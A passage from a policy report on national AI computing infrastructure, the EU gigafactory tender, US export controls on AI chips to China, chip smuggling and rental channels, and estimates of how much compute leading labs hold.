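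| Yotta's H100s, India | Yotta | Yotta, with subsidies for approved users | Running | 8,200 | 1.2 |
| Stargate UAE, first 35,000 chips | G42 | OpenAI | Installing | 87,500 | 13 |
| HUMAIN, first phase, Saudi Arabia | HUMAIN | HUMAIN | Announced | 45,000 | 6 |
| One large EU gigafactory, minimum size | Private consortium | Consortium, except for the public share | Bidding | 100,000 | 14 |

Training Grok 3 took about 19 times as much compute as training GPT-4, which is more than any of these machines could deliver in 100 days. Colossus 2 could deliver more than 200 times GPT-4's training compute in that time.

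### Public machines for researchers

JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in western Germany, is the largest of the public machines. It has 23,536 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, each about as fast at arithmetic as an H100. EuroHPC JU, the joint body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, paid about half of the roughly €500 million cost, and German federal and state governments paid the rest. EuroHPC JU allocates its share of the computing time through calls open to researchers, companies and public bodies across Europe, and German science bodies allocate the rest.

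Using the whole machine, JUPITER could complete a training run of GPT-4's size in about four weeks. But many projects share JUPITER, and giving it to one team for a month would stop everyone else's work.

The EU's "AI factories" are centres that offer computing time and expert help, usually at an existing supercomputer. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) counts 19 of them, plus 13 smaller "antennas", and says they support start-ups and small firms for free. State of AI Report lists the factories' new machines as having more than 8,000 Blackwell chips in Bologna, 1,920 in Barcelona, 860 in Stuttgart and 400 in Linköping, Sweden. Together these would have about 28,000 H100e, slightly more than JUPITER, but in October all four were still only announced, although Barcelona had planned to install its chips by mid-year.

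Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 GH200s. The University of Bristol runs it as part of the AI Research Resource, a government programme that gives researchers and small companies computing time if their proposals succeed. The government has also promised priority access for its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Britain plans to expand the programme's capacity twentyfold by 2030.

In Japan, the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology rents out time on ABCI 3.0, which has 6,128 H200s. Private companies have more computing capacity. SoftBank's four groups of Nvidia chips are the equivalent of about 18,000 H100s, nearly three times ABCI 3.0. The economy ministry has subsidised some of this capacity.

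Hangang is South Korea's sixth national supercomputer and its first in eight years. 송 (2026) reports in *국가 슈퍼컴 6호기 '한강' 가동…AI 기반 과학기술 혁신 지원* that the state institute KISTI launched it on 2 November and planned to open it fully in December after a trial period. It cost 370 billion won (roughly $260 million) and is meant to support AI-based science and a national research programme called K-Moonshot, according to 서울신문's *GPU 8400장 탑재 슈퍼컴 ‘한강’ 본격 가동… K문샷 돕는다* (2026).

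South Korea's Hangang supercomputer has 8,496 GPUs. Universities and companies can use it, but the government has already set aside most of the capacity for research and national projects (Jungco, *South Korea’s 614-Petaflop Supercomputer Explained*, 2026). Hangang entered the TOP500 in 12th place with 342.6 petaflop/s (이데일리, *국가 슈퍼컴 6호기 '한강' 세계 순위 12위 기록*, 2026).

### Buying chips in bulk: South Korea and India

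South Korea has a much larger plan alongside Hangang. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that the country would get 260,000 of its chips. State of AI Report puts the government's share at up to 50,000, starting with 13,000. Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai and the internet company Naver are due to get the rest. The chips would total at most 650,000 H100e, and probably less because some are a slower model without high-bandwidth memory.

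Cloud companies run the government's chips. By October 2026 NHN Cloud was running 6,120 of them and Kakao 2,040. NHN also has 1,536 chips of the same generation for its own use. The 8,160 government chips come to about 20,000 H100e, more than twice Hangang's capacity. They were running less than a year after the announcement. They are split among several clusters at two companies, so the largest training run they could support is smaller than the total suggests.

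SK Telecom's A.X K1, a Korean model, gives an idea of how much computing power such a programme needs. It is part of the government's Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project and has 519 billion parameters, but uses only 33 billion for each token. According to CNAS, the company trained it on about 10 trillion tokens over 73 days, using 1,024 to 1,536 of its own H200s. By the rule of six, the run took 6 × 3.3 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹³, or about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of GPT-4's total. Hangang could repeat it in eight days at 35% utilisation.

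India subsidises computing time on chips that companies own. Under the IndiaAI Mission, cloud companies offer GPUs at agreed hourly rates, and the government pays up to 40% of the bill for the start-ups and researchers it approves. Officials put the pool at more than 38,000 chips in late 2025. That total includes several makes and generations, so any conversion to H100e is rough.

Far fewer of India's newest chips are clearly in use. Yotta, one of the main suppliers, had 8,192 H100s running in November 2025. It planned to open a site near Delhi in August 2026 with 20,736 B300s, which would add the equivalent of about 52,000 H100s, but in October State of AI Report still listed the site as "announced". The developer Sarvam has used 4,096 of Yotta's H100s, which could do about 60% of GPT-4's training computation in 100 days.

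Korea's approach gives the government more control over how its chips are used, while India avoids paying for machines that may stand idle. India's approach is also easier to adjust, because officials can move the subsidy to newer chips each year. For a large training run, though, India's government would have to persuade one supplier to take machines away from its other customers.

### Hosting foreign companies: the UAE and Saudi Arabia

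Stargate UAE could become far larger than any of the public machines. The Emirati company G42 owns the site, near Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI is the user. State of AI Report cites OpenAI as saying that 35,000 GB300s were being installed there in October, which would supply about 87,500 H100e. Epoch AI projected that the site would have 250,000 H100e in December 2026 and 2 million in January 2028.

The two figures for 2026 may cover different portions of the same project. OpenAI announced a 200-megawatt first phase, which could support about 236,000 H100e at Colossus 2's efficiency. Epoch AI's figure is close to that, while 35,000 GB300s would need only about 74 megawatts. Neither source confirms that the whole phase is running.

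OpenAI decides what to train on this site, so the UAE gains a large AI industry but not control of a large AI programme. The Abu Dhabi government's own cloud is much smaller, at roughly 10,000 H100e. It is meant to run government services and keep sensitive data in the emirate, and the American company Oracle operates it.

HUMAIN, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, develops Arabic language models and plans to rent computing capacity to foreign companies, including xAI. State of AI Report puts the first phase at 18,000 GB300s and the eventual total at up to 600,000. The full 600,000 would equal about 1.5 million H100e, roughly the size of Colossus 2 today, but the index doesn't list any of these chips as running.

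Both countries need American licences for the chips, so their plans depend on decisions in Washington as well as on money and electricity. A host has some leverage over its tenant because it controls the land and the electricity supply. If it used that leverage to take over the machines, it would probably lose access to the next generation of chips.

### The EU's planned gigafactories

The EU's AI gigafactories are the closest of these programmes to public support for frontier training. The plan is for private consortia to build and own up to seven sites, and for the EU and member states to buy part of the computing time. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) sets out two sizes:

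| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size, phase 1 | 25,000 H100e | 40,000 H100e |
| Minimum size, phase 2 | 75,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
| EU money, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money, phase 2 | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

At their minimum sizes, the seven sites would have 220,000 H100e in phase 1 and 600,000 in phase 2, which is about two-fifths of what Colossus 2 has now.

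Supporters of Europe's AI gigafactories usually quote an investment of €30 billion, with €10 billion from public funds and €20 billion from companies (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*). The EU has firmly committed only €1 billion, which member states have to match. Phase 2 funding depends on the next EU budget, which starts in 2028.

The EU will also pay no more than 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment. To collect the full €1 billion, a large site would have to spend at least €5.9 billion on equipment. EuroHPC JU estimates that a whole gigafactory would cost at least €4–5 billion, so a €4 billion site would get less than €700 million from the EU.

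#### How the tender counts chips

The tender has its own definition of an H100-equivalent. For each number format, it combines a chip's arithmetic speed with a speed based on its memory bandwidth:

**score = 1 ÷ (1/arithmetic speed + 1/memory-based speed)**

It then takes a weighted sum, with 35% of the weight on 16-bit formats, 37.5% on 8-bit, 22.5% on 4-bit and 5% on 32-bit. The H100 scores zero for the 4-bit formats because it has no circuits for them.

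Newer chips do have these circuits, so they score well. At Nvidia's advertised speeds, a GB200 scores about 3.4 H100e, compared with 2.5 by 16-bit speed alone. The tender has preset scores for common chips, which presumably follow the same formula. If so, a consortium could meet the 100,000 minimum with about 29,000 GB200s. By 16-bit speed, those are equivalent to only 73,000 H100s, and a 100-day run on them would use about 10 times GPT-4's training compute instead of 14.

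#### What the public share could train

Public bodies would get only part of each site. If the EU pays the maximum 17% of equipment costs and member states match it, public money would cover about 23% of the construction cost, because equipment makes up about two-thirds of that cost at the prices Epoch AI reports for large sites. This excludes electricity and staff. If everyone paid the same hourly price, the public share of a 100,000 H100e site would be about 23,000 H100e, roughly the capacity of JUPITER.

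The same share of the hours is equivalent to using the whole site for 84 days a year. That would be long enough for a large training run, which is the strongest argument for buying part of a big machine instead of owning a small one. But under the tender, operators would provide such a block of time only "on a best-efforts basis" and by mutual agreement. The tender also reserves about 40% of the initial purchase at large sites for ready-made AI services, such as hosted models for public offices. A binding right to the whole machine for a few months would make the gigafactories much more useful to a national AGI project.

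Lockwood, a commentator on supercomputing, argues that the gigafactories look more like a subsidy for private enterprise than a traditional public resource. This fairly describes the ownership, since the consortium keeps the machine and sells most of its time. But the public bodies receive computing time in return for their payments over five years, so the subsidy is small if they pay the market rate for time they would have bought anyway, and large if much of that time goes unused.

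#### Delays and doubts among the bidders

The tender is behind schedule. Bids for large sites were due on 3 December 2026, three weeks after the original deadline. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), bids for medium sites are now due on 4 February 2027 because some member states needed more time to approve their budgets. Winners will have up to 18 months after signing to start operating, so the first sites are unlikely to open before the second half of 2028.

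Companies' interest is mixed. Nokia, Telia, Nscale and two other firms have teamed up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory, according to Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026). But the German construction company Hochtief has reportedly lost Vodafone and the cloud company Ionos as partners, according to FinanzNachrichten's *Bericht* (2026).

Deutsche Telekom's position is more informative because it already runs an AI site in Munich. Bernhard writes in *Ausverkauft* that the company has sold all of the site's capacity and is doubling the number of chips. But its chief executive, Timotheus Höttges, has set conditions for a gigafactory bid because the tender promises too little use. Munich has up to 10,000 Blackwell chips, or 25,000 H100e. That the site sold out is good evidence of demand for a site of phase 1 size, but weaker evidence that customers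 would fill one three or four times as large.

### What "sovereign" ownership secures

Owning a cluster, unlike renting one, lets a government decide which projects run and keep using the machine for a while after a dispute with the supplier. A foreign cloud company could cut off a rented cluster in a day, whereas an owned one would keep working with the software already installed until the operator ran out of spare parts or needed an update it couldn't get. A stock of spare chips would keep it running longer.

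A national data centre doesn't guarantee that a country can get its next machine. CNAS finds that Nvidia supplies GPUs for 45% of the infrastructure projects it studied, and that American companies are involved in most projects at nearly every layer, from chips to cloud software. It concludes that a national data centre shifts a country's dependence from one layer of American technology to another.

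The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and summer 2026. Countries may be becoming more independent, but a project can use American chips without naming the supplier as a partner. A list of the chips in each of those projects would settle the question.

The EU's rules show which dependencies a government can address. EuroHPC JU defines sovereignty as the ability to "master key technologies" and keep autonomous control of the site. A company under European control must lead each consortium, the site must be in the EU, and European law must govern its core data. Operators must plan to use European cloud and AI software within four years of opening. Under the tender, bidders need only consider European chips.

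Major customers, including American cloud companies, can run their own portions of a gigafactory without meeting most of these conditions, though the site must still screen their users. *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter from the European AI Forum on behalf of more than 3,000 companies, had warned in March that public money could deepen dependence on foreign cloud providers. This exception makes that more likely, but it also makes the sites easier to finance, because those providers are among the few customers that could fill them.

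### Is the spending worthwhile?

The case for public machines is strongest in research. Many useful experiments need a few hundred or a few thousand chips, and a machine like Hangang can run several at once. It also lets university teams train models as large as A.X K1 and publish how they did it, which companies often won't. Smaller projects can matter too, such as the $4.2 million shared facility that the University of Cape Town is building, which aims to serve about 100 users in its first year and 300 by its third.

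Running large clusters also teaches engineers to handle hardware failures and slow networks, and they can learn many of these skills on public machines of 5,000 to 24,000 chips. A country without large clusters would have to hire experienced engineers from abroad before it could attempt a frontier run.

Bargaining power is a weaker argument. Large orders get suppliers' attention, and the European Commission has signed letters of intent on chip supply with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026). But letters of intent are not delivery contracts, and private buyers order far more chips than any of these governments. A country has more leverage if it makes something the suppliers need. South Korea's lead in high-bandwidth memory, for example, probably improves its access to Nvidia chips more than Hangang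 does.

The main objection is that public machines age quickly. Hangang is entering service with chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which first shipped in 2022. A machine of its size would have had 8.5% of the computing power of the world's largest AI site in September 2024, but by November 2026 the share was 0.6%. This matters little for most research because old chips still work, but they use more electricity for each calculation. If efficiency keeps improving by a factor of 1.4 a year, a five-year-old machine will need more than five times as much electricity as a new one for the same work.

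For frontier training, size is a more serious problem than age. A large gigafactory is unlikely to reach 100,000 H100e, the size of the leading site in September 2024, before 2029. By then it would have about 2% of the computing power that Epoch AI projects for Stargate New Mexico at the end of 2028.

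## Export controls, and how chips and computing time cross borders

Most countries that buy AI chips depend on American designs, so the US government can influence how large their clusters can be. It does so through export controls, which require a government licence to sell or supply certain technology abroad. The main target is China, where companies want far more advanced chips than Chinese factories can make. Chinese developers buy American chips under licence, rent time on them in other countries, or use smuggled ones.

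### How the rules rate a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export office, writes the rules. Since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it has rated AI chips mainly by "total processing performance", or TPP:

**TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits**

An H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, but the numbers are half as long, so the TPP is the same. If formats give different results, the highest TPP counts. The calculation ignores manufacturers' "sparse" speeds.

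Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China. To stop buyers from getting around this limit by combining many small chips that each fall just below it, BIS also uses "performance density", which is TPP divided by the die area in square millimetres. The rules cover data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2, and those with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6.

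Nvidia designed the H20 to fit between these limits. Its TPP is 2,368 and its density about 2.9.

| Chip | Speed in 16 bits (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4.0 TB/s |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2.0 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4.8 TB/s |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 6.0 TB/s |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8.0 TB/s |

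A seller needs a US licence to send a covered chip to China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to supply a company anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those places. The rules also cover foreign-made chips if the factory used American technology, so the US government can control chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

Saudi Arabia and many other countries also need licences. The United Arab Emirates did too until July 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) let the country's government and certain companies receive advanced chips without individual licences, according to the bureau's *News and Updates* (2026). BIS could withdraw this permission.

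### Controls on manufacturing tools and memory

Chip controls limit what a Chinese developer can buy this year. Controls on manufacturing tools work more slowly but last longer, because a factory can use one machine for a decade or more. Tool controls also depend less on the machine's speed than on what the factory makes. Under the October 2022 rule and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), a tool that needs no licence for a factory making older chips may need one for a factory making advanced chips. The Netherlands and Japan have their own rules for the machines their companies make.

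BIS tightened these controls in August 2025 by ending an exemption for a few foreign chipmakers with factories in China. It said it would license tools to keep those factories running, but not to expand or upgrade them. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking tools, agreed to pay a penalty of about $252 million for shipping $126 million of equipment to a blacklisted Chinese company without a licence. The penalty was the legal maximum, twice the value of the goods.

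The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) brought HBM under control in December 2024. It set a limit on memory bandwidth per square millimetre, which all HBM then in production exceeded. The limit applies to memory sold separately. Memory inside a finished AI chip falls under the rules for that chip, so a licence for the chip can let through memory that is barred as a separate product. McGuire points out that the H200 contains HBM3E, which American rules bar from China when sold on its own.

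Another rule is meant to prevent a repeat of TSMC's production of nearly three million Ascend dies. Chip factories and packaging plants must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless its designer has approval or they can show that it is not one. BIS narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

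### From October 2022 to the H200 decision

The first controls, in October 2022, covered chips that at least matched Nvidia's A100 in both arithmetic speed and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower links than the H100 but almost all of its arithmetic speed, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. The 2023 revision dropped the link-speed test and added one for performance density, and these changes brought the H800 under the controls. Nvidia then made the H20 to comply with the revised rules.

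In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. This "diffusion rule" would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for close allies, and would have controlled the parameters of some advanced AI models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule, Issues Targeted Guidance*, BIS argued that the rule burdened companies and offended countries in its second tier.

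The withdrawal left it unclear whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences. About a year later, the Commerce Department said in guidance that they did, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had. Nobody has established how many chips reached those subsidiaries in the meantime.

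Policy on Nvidia's H20 changed even faster. The Trump administration stopped sales to China in April 2025, which Nvidia said cost it more than $10 billion, according to Briefly's *US GPU export rules put Chinese buyers last*. The administration reversed the decision in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume sales to get China to ship rare earth minerals and magnets again, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. The Chinese government then blocked imports of the H20.

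On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its near-automatic refusal of licences for such sales with case-by-case review. The policy covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X falls just within these limits.

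Applicants must certify that the sales will not delay any American customer's order (Federal Register, 2026). The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Sending the chips through the United States also let the government collect a 25% tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

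The easier policy applies only to chips bound for China or Macau. BIS will consider an application from Alibaba for H200s on its merits if the chips are for a data centre in Hangzhou, but will apply a presumption of denial if Alibaba wants to own the same chips in Malaysia.

### What Washington approved

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing records. BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, across 21 applications, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). That is about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million chips Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. The table shows the buyers named in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), who account for about two-thirds of the approved chips.

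| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | – |

The repeated figure of 75,000 chips fits a per-customer limit that American officials had discussed, according to Particle News' *US Weighs 75,000-Unit Cap on China AI Chips*. If BIS did apply such a limit, it was loose, since ByteDance and Tencent each reached 150,000 because AMD's licences named their subsidiaries.

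Even if each chip counts as only one H100, the approved chips would match the computing power Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's entire 2026 chip production. But the records list them as "Approved, not shipped". The records are dated 11 May, months before Nvidia's first deliveries, so they don't show any later shipments.

### How many chips arrived

The best evidence of deliveries is Nvidia's revenue. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported that in August the company had shipped its first H200s but still expected no data-centre revenue from China. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that shipments had stopped, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a Reuters report. She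 gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

Nvidia has not said how many chips it delivered. At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips; at $40,000 it would buy 60,000, and at $25,000 it would buy 96,000. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the deliveries probably added about as much computing power as Huawei's Horinger site has. The deliveries came to roughly a tenth of the total approved. AMD has not said how many of its approved chips it delivered, so total deliveries could be higher.

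Beijing discouraged purchases, which explains part of the shortfall but probably not most of it. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* says that China's government had ordered new state-funded data centres to use domestic chips, which removed one group of customers. But Particle News reports that Beijing also allowed Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to buy a first batch of roughly 400,000 H200s, about five times as many as seem to have arrived.

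Delays in the US and at Nvidia seem to have mattered more than China's actions. Nvidia told ABC News that review and licensing had taken more than half a year. While waiting, it reportedly made only about 250,000 H200s for China and moved its remaining capacity at TSMC to newer chips. It then stopped shipping despite having licences. Officials in Beijing may also have pressed companies not to use their permission, which would make China's role larger. A dated list of cancelled orders would help show how much each side contributed.

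### Renting chips abroad, and Megaspeed

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an Nvidia chip could usually rent one, as long as the chip stayed outside China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called this a path of least resistance for companies under export restrictions.

Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, built the best-known business of this kind. It bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). At the typical hardware prices Epoch AI reports, that would pay for about 150 megawatts of equipment, or roughly 120,000 to 180,000 H100 equivalents, depending on the chips.

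Other deals are smaller or less certain. The Chinese company INF Tech rented 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. Together, these would be slightly faster than Britain's Isambard-AI. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of training its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand. According to Gear Live, no court or agency has ruled on the accusation.

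American investigators suspect that Megaspeed also sent chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected a site in Singapore with local police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, which is still open. Its public statement alleged no wrongdoing by Nvidia or by Commerce officials.

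*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) describes the case becoming a political crisis in November 2026. In its account, House Democrats asked whether Nvidia had contacted the investigators and whether anyone had halted the inquiry.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of delaying action on Megaspeed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the resulting rule. McGuire called that unprecedented and took it as proof that Commerce had resisted, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

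### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes the rule effective on its publication in the Federal Register, which was on 19 November. TechSpot, however, reported that the rule took effect as soon as the bureau released it on 16 November.

The rule controls the use of the hardware rather than the rental service. A seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if the seller knows the site will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. An operator that later starts serving such customers also needs a licence. BIS will review applications case by case.

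"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, at one site or across sites operated as one. That is about 760 H100s, or roughly 300 Blackwell chips. At 35% utilisation, 760 H100s could repeat the training of SK Telecom's A.X K1 in about three months, but a run of GPT-4's size would take two and a half years. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power at a single site for experiments and modest models, but not for frontier training.

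Operators already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for a social media feed. This exemption could be hard to police, because operators can switch the same chips from running a recommender to training a language model.

Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, at least in how quickly they can get chips. The rule that set these requirements also formally ended the diffusion rule.

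The rule soon led companies to delay or cancel AI cloud business. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train more at home and use foreign sites to run finished models. Cloud contracts often last several years, so the sum can't be converted directly into a number of chips.

A later administration could reverse the rule, as the H20 decisions showed, but a law would be harder to undo. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud computing. The bill was still pending in December.

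### Smuggling

Public court records show only a small part of the chip smuggling. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) counts four federal cases since 2025, which together involve hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips.

SemiAnalysis's estimate is far higher, at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China, according to Nanos and colleagues. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* puts this at up to 1.5 million chips. At Epoch AI's typical prices, that many chips would cost about $45 billion, at least 45 times the total for prosecuted cases if that total is less than $1 billion. The gap doesn't disprove the estimate, since prosecutors usually catch only some offenders, but it means the estimate depends almost entirely on SemiAnalysis's own data.

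The table puts the three channels on one scale. The conversions from money or power to H100e are rough.

| Channel | Estimated volume | Approximate H100e | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed purchase | $2.4 billion of Nvidia chips in one quarter | 60,000–96,000 | Nvidia's accounts |
| Rental abroad | At least $4.6 billion of servers at Megaspeed | 120,000–180,000 | Press investigations of one company |
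| Smuggling | More than 1.5 gigawatts | 1.2–1.8 million | SemiAnalysis's data |

The rows may overlap, because investigators suspect that some of Megaspeed's servers reached China. The rental row also leaves out every other provider, so the true rental figure is probably much higher.

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power, and SemiAnalysis's figure implies an even larger share. If the Chinese industry ministry's count of 2.6 million H100e includes every AI chip in the country, smuggled chips alone would be 45–70% of it. The count may well miss many smuggled chips, because their owners have good reason not to report them. By either estimate, licensed sales are the smallest of the three channels, although they have taken up much of the political debate.

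### Whether the controls limit Chinese training

McGuire and the Institute for Progress defend the controls, arguing that computing power is America's main advantage in AI and that China can't replace the chips it is unable to buy. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to computing power as its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper. American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese rivals. McGuire attributes the gap mainly to China's lack of chips, though the American companies also have larger revenues and easier access to capital.

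The licence applications are stronger evidence of buyers' interest. Nvidia and AMD asked to sell 3.4 million chips, nearly four times Huawei's estimated output for 2026. The companies may have asked for more than they expected to get, but they are unlikely to have applied to sell so many unless buyers were seriously interested.

The effect of the controls depends partly on how much computing power China can produce itself. McGuire estimated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Progress (2026) thought the January rule could allow up to one million chips, about four times China's own output for the year. Epoch AI later published a much higher estimate of Huawei's production, by which a million H200s would only slightly exceed Huawei's output but would still have more than doubled China's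 new supply. Actual deliveries were a small fraction of even one million chips.

Smuggling and rental are the main problem for this argument, because controls can't hold back much training if China obtains half its computing power by getting around them. Supporters blame slow and incomplete enforcement. The Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* cites Huawei's stockpiling before the rules took effect, the dies from TSMC, and DeepSeek's legal purchases before BIS closed the H800 gap as examples. These examples are real, but if supporters treat a Chinese lag as proof that controls work and Chinese progress as proof only that enforcement was weak, no result could count against the policy.

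The February 2027 deadline offers a fairer test of whether rental was important. If it was, Chinese developers should find it harder to do large training runs once they can no longer rent, unless they get more chips at home or through smugglers. A quick move to domestic clusters with no loss of scale would seriously weaken the supporters' case.

### Whether they speed up Chinese chips

Huang argued in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was a disservice to the United States. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* goes further and concludes that export controls backfired by encouraging investment in Chinese chips. Its best evidence is the order that state-funded data centres use domestic suppliers, which gives Huawei and others guaranteed customers.

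The Chinese government was funding its chip industry long before 2022, and it kept favouring domestic chips after the US offered the H20 and H200. The Institute for Security and Technology found that allowing H200 sales did not appear to change China's push for independence in chips. McGuire interprets China's refusal of the H20 as a bargaining tactic to get better chips. The later H200 offer is consistent with that interpretation, but it is hard to prove.

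The controls have probably increased Chinese demand for domestic chips more than they have increased the supply. A company that can't buy from Nvidia has a strong reason to adapt its software to Huawei's chips, and that work will remain useful if the controls end. But having guaranteed customers doesn't get SMIC the newest lithography machines or raise CXMT's memory yields. Controls on chipmaking tools are therefore important to the supporters' case, because without them the extra demand could make production grow much faster.

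BIS officials have made a different argument for sales. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, said in January that controlled exports of the H200 would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". The idea is that developers who build software for Nvidia chips will keep buying them. Licensed deliveries were too small and too brief to show whether large Chinese buyers would cut their Huawei orders if H200s were freely available.

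### What they cost American companies

McGuire accepts that Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China before the controls, so the potential loss is large. The $10 billion Nvidia attributed to the H20 ban and the cloud contracts delayed since November are more recent signs of that loss.

Nvidia's net loss from export controls is smaller while chips are scarce, because it can use the same factory capacity to make chips for other buyers. It did so in 2026, when it moved production from H200s for China to its newer Vera Rubin chips. The H200 policy accounts for this trade-off by requiring applicants to show that their sales to China will not delay American orders. If demand outside China fell far enough to leave Nvidia with unsold chips, the same controls would cost it much more.

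## What a research programme can attempt with the computing power it has

No matter how a programme gets its chips, it usually spends only a small share of their time on final training runs and much more on experiments to find out what is worth training.

### How laboratories divide their chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, including chips they rented.

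| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

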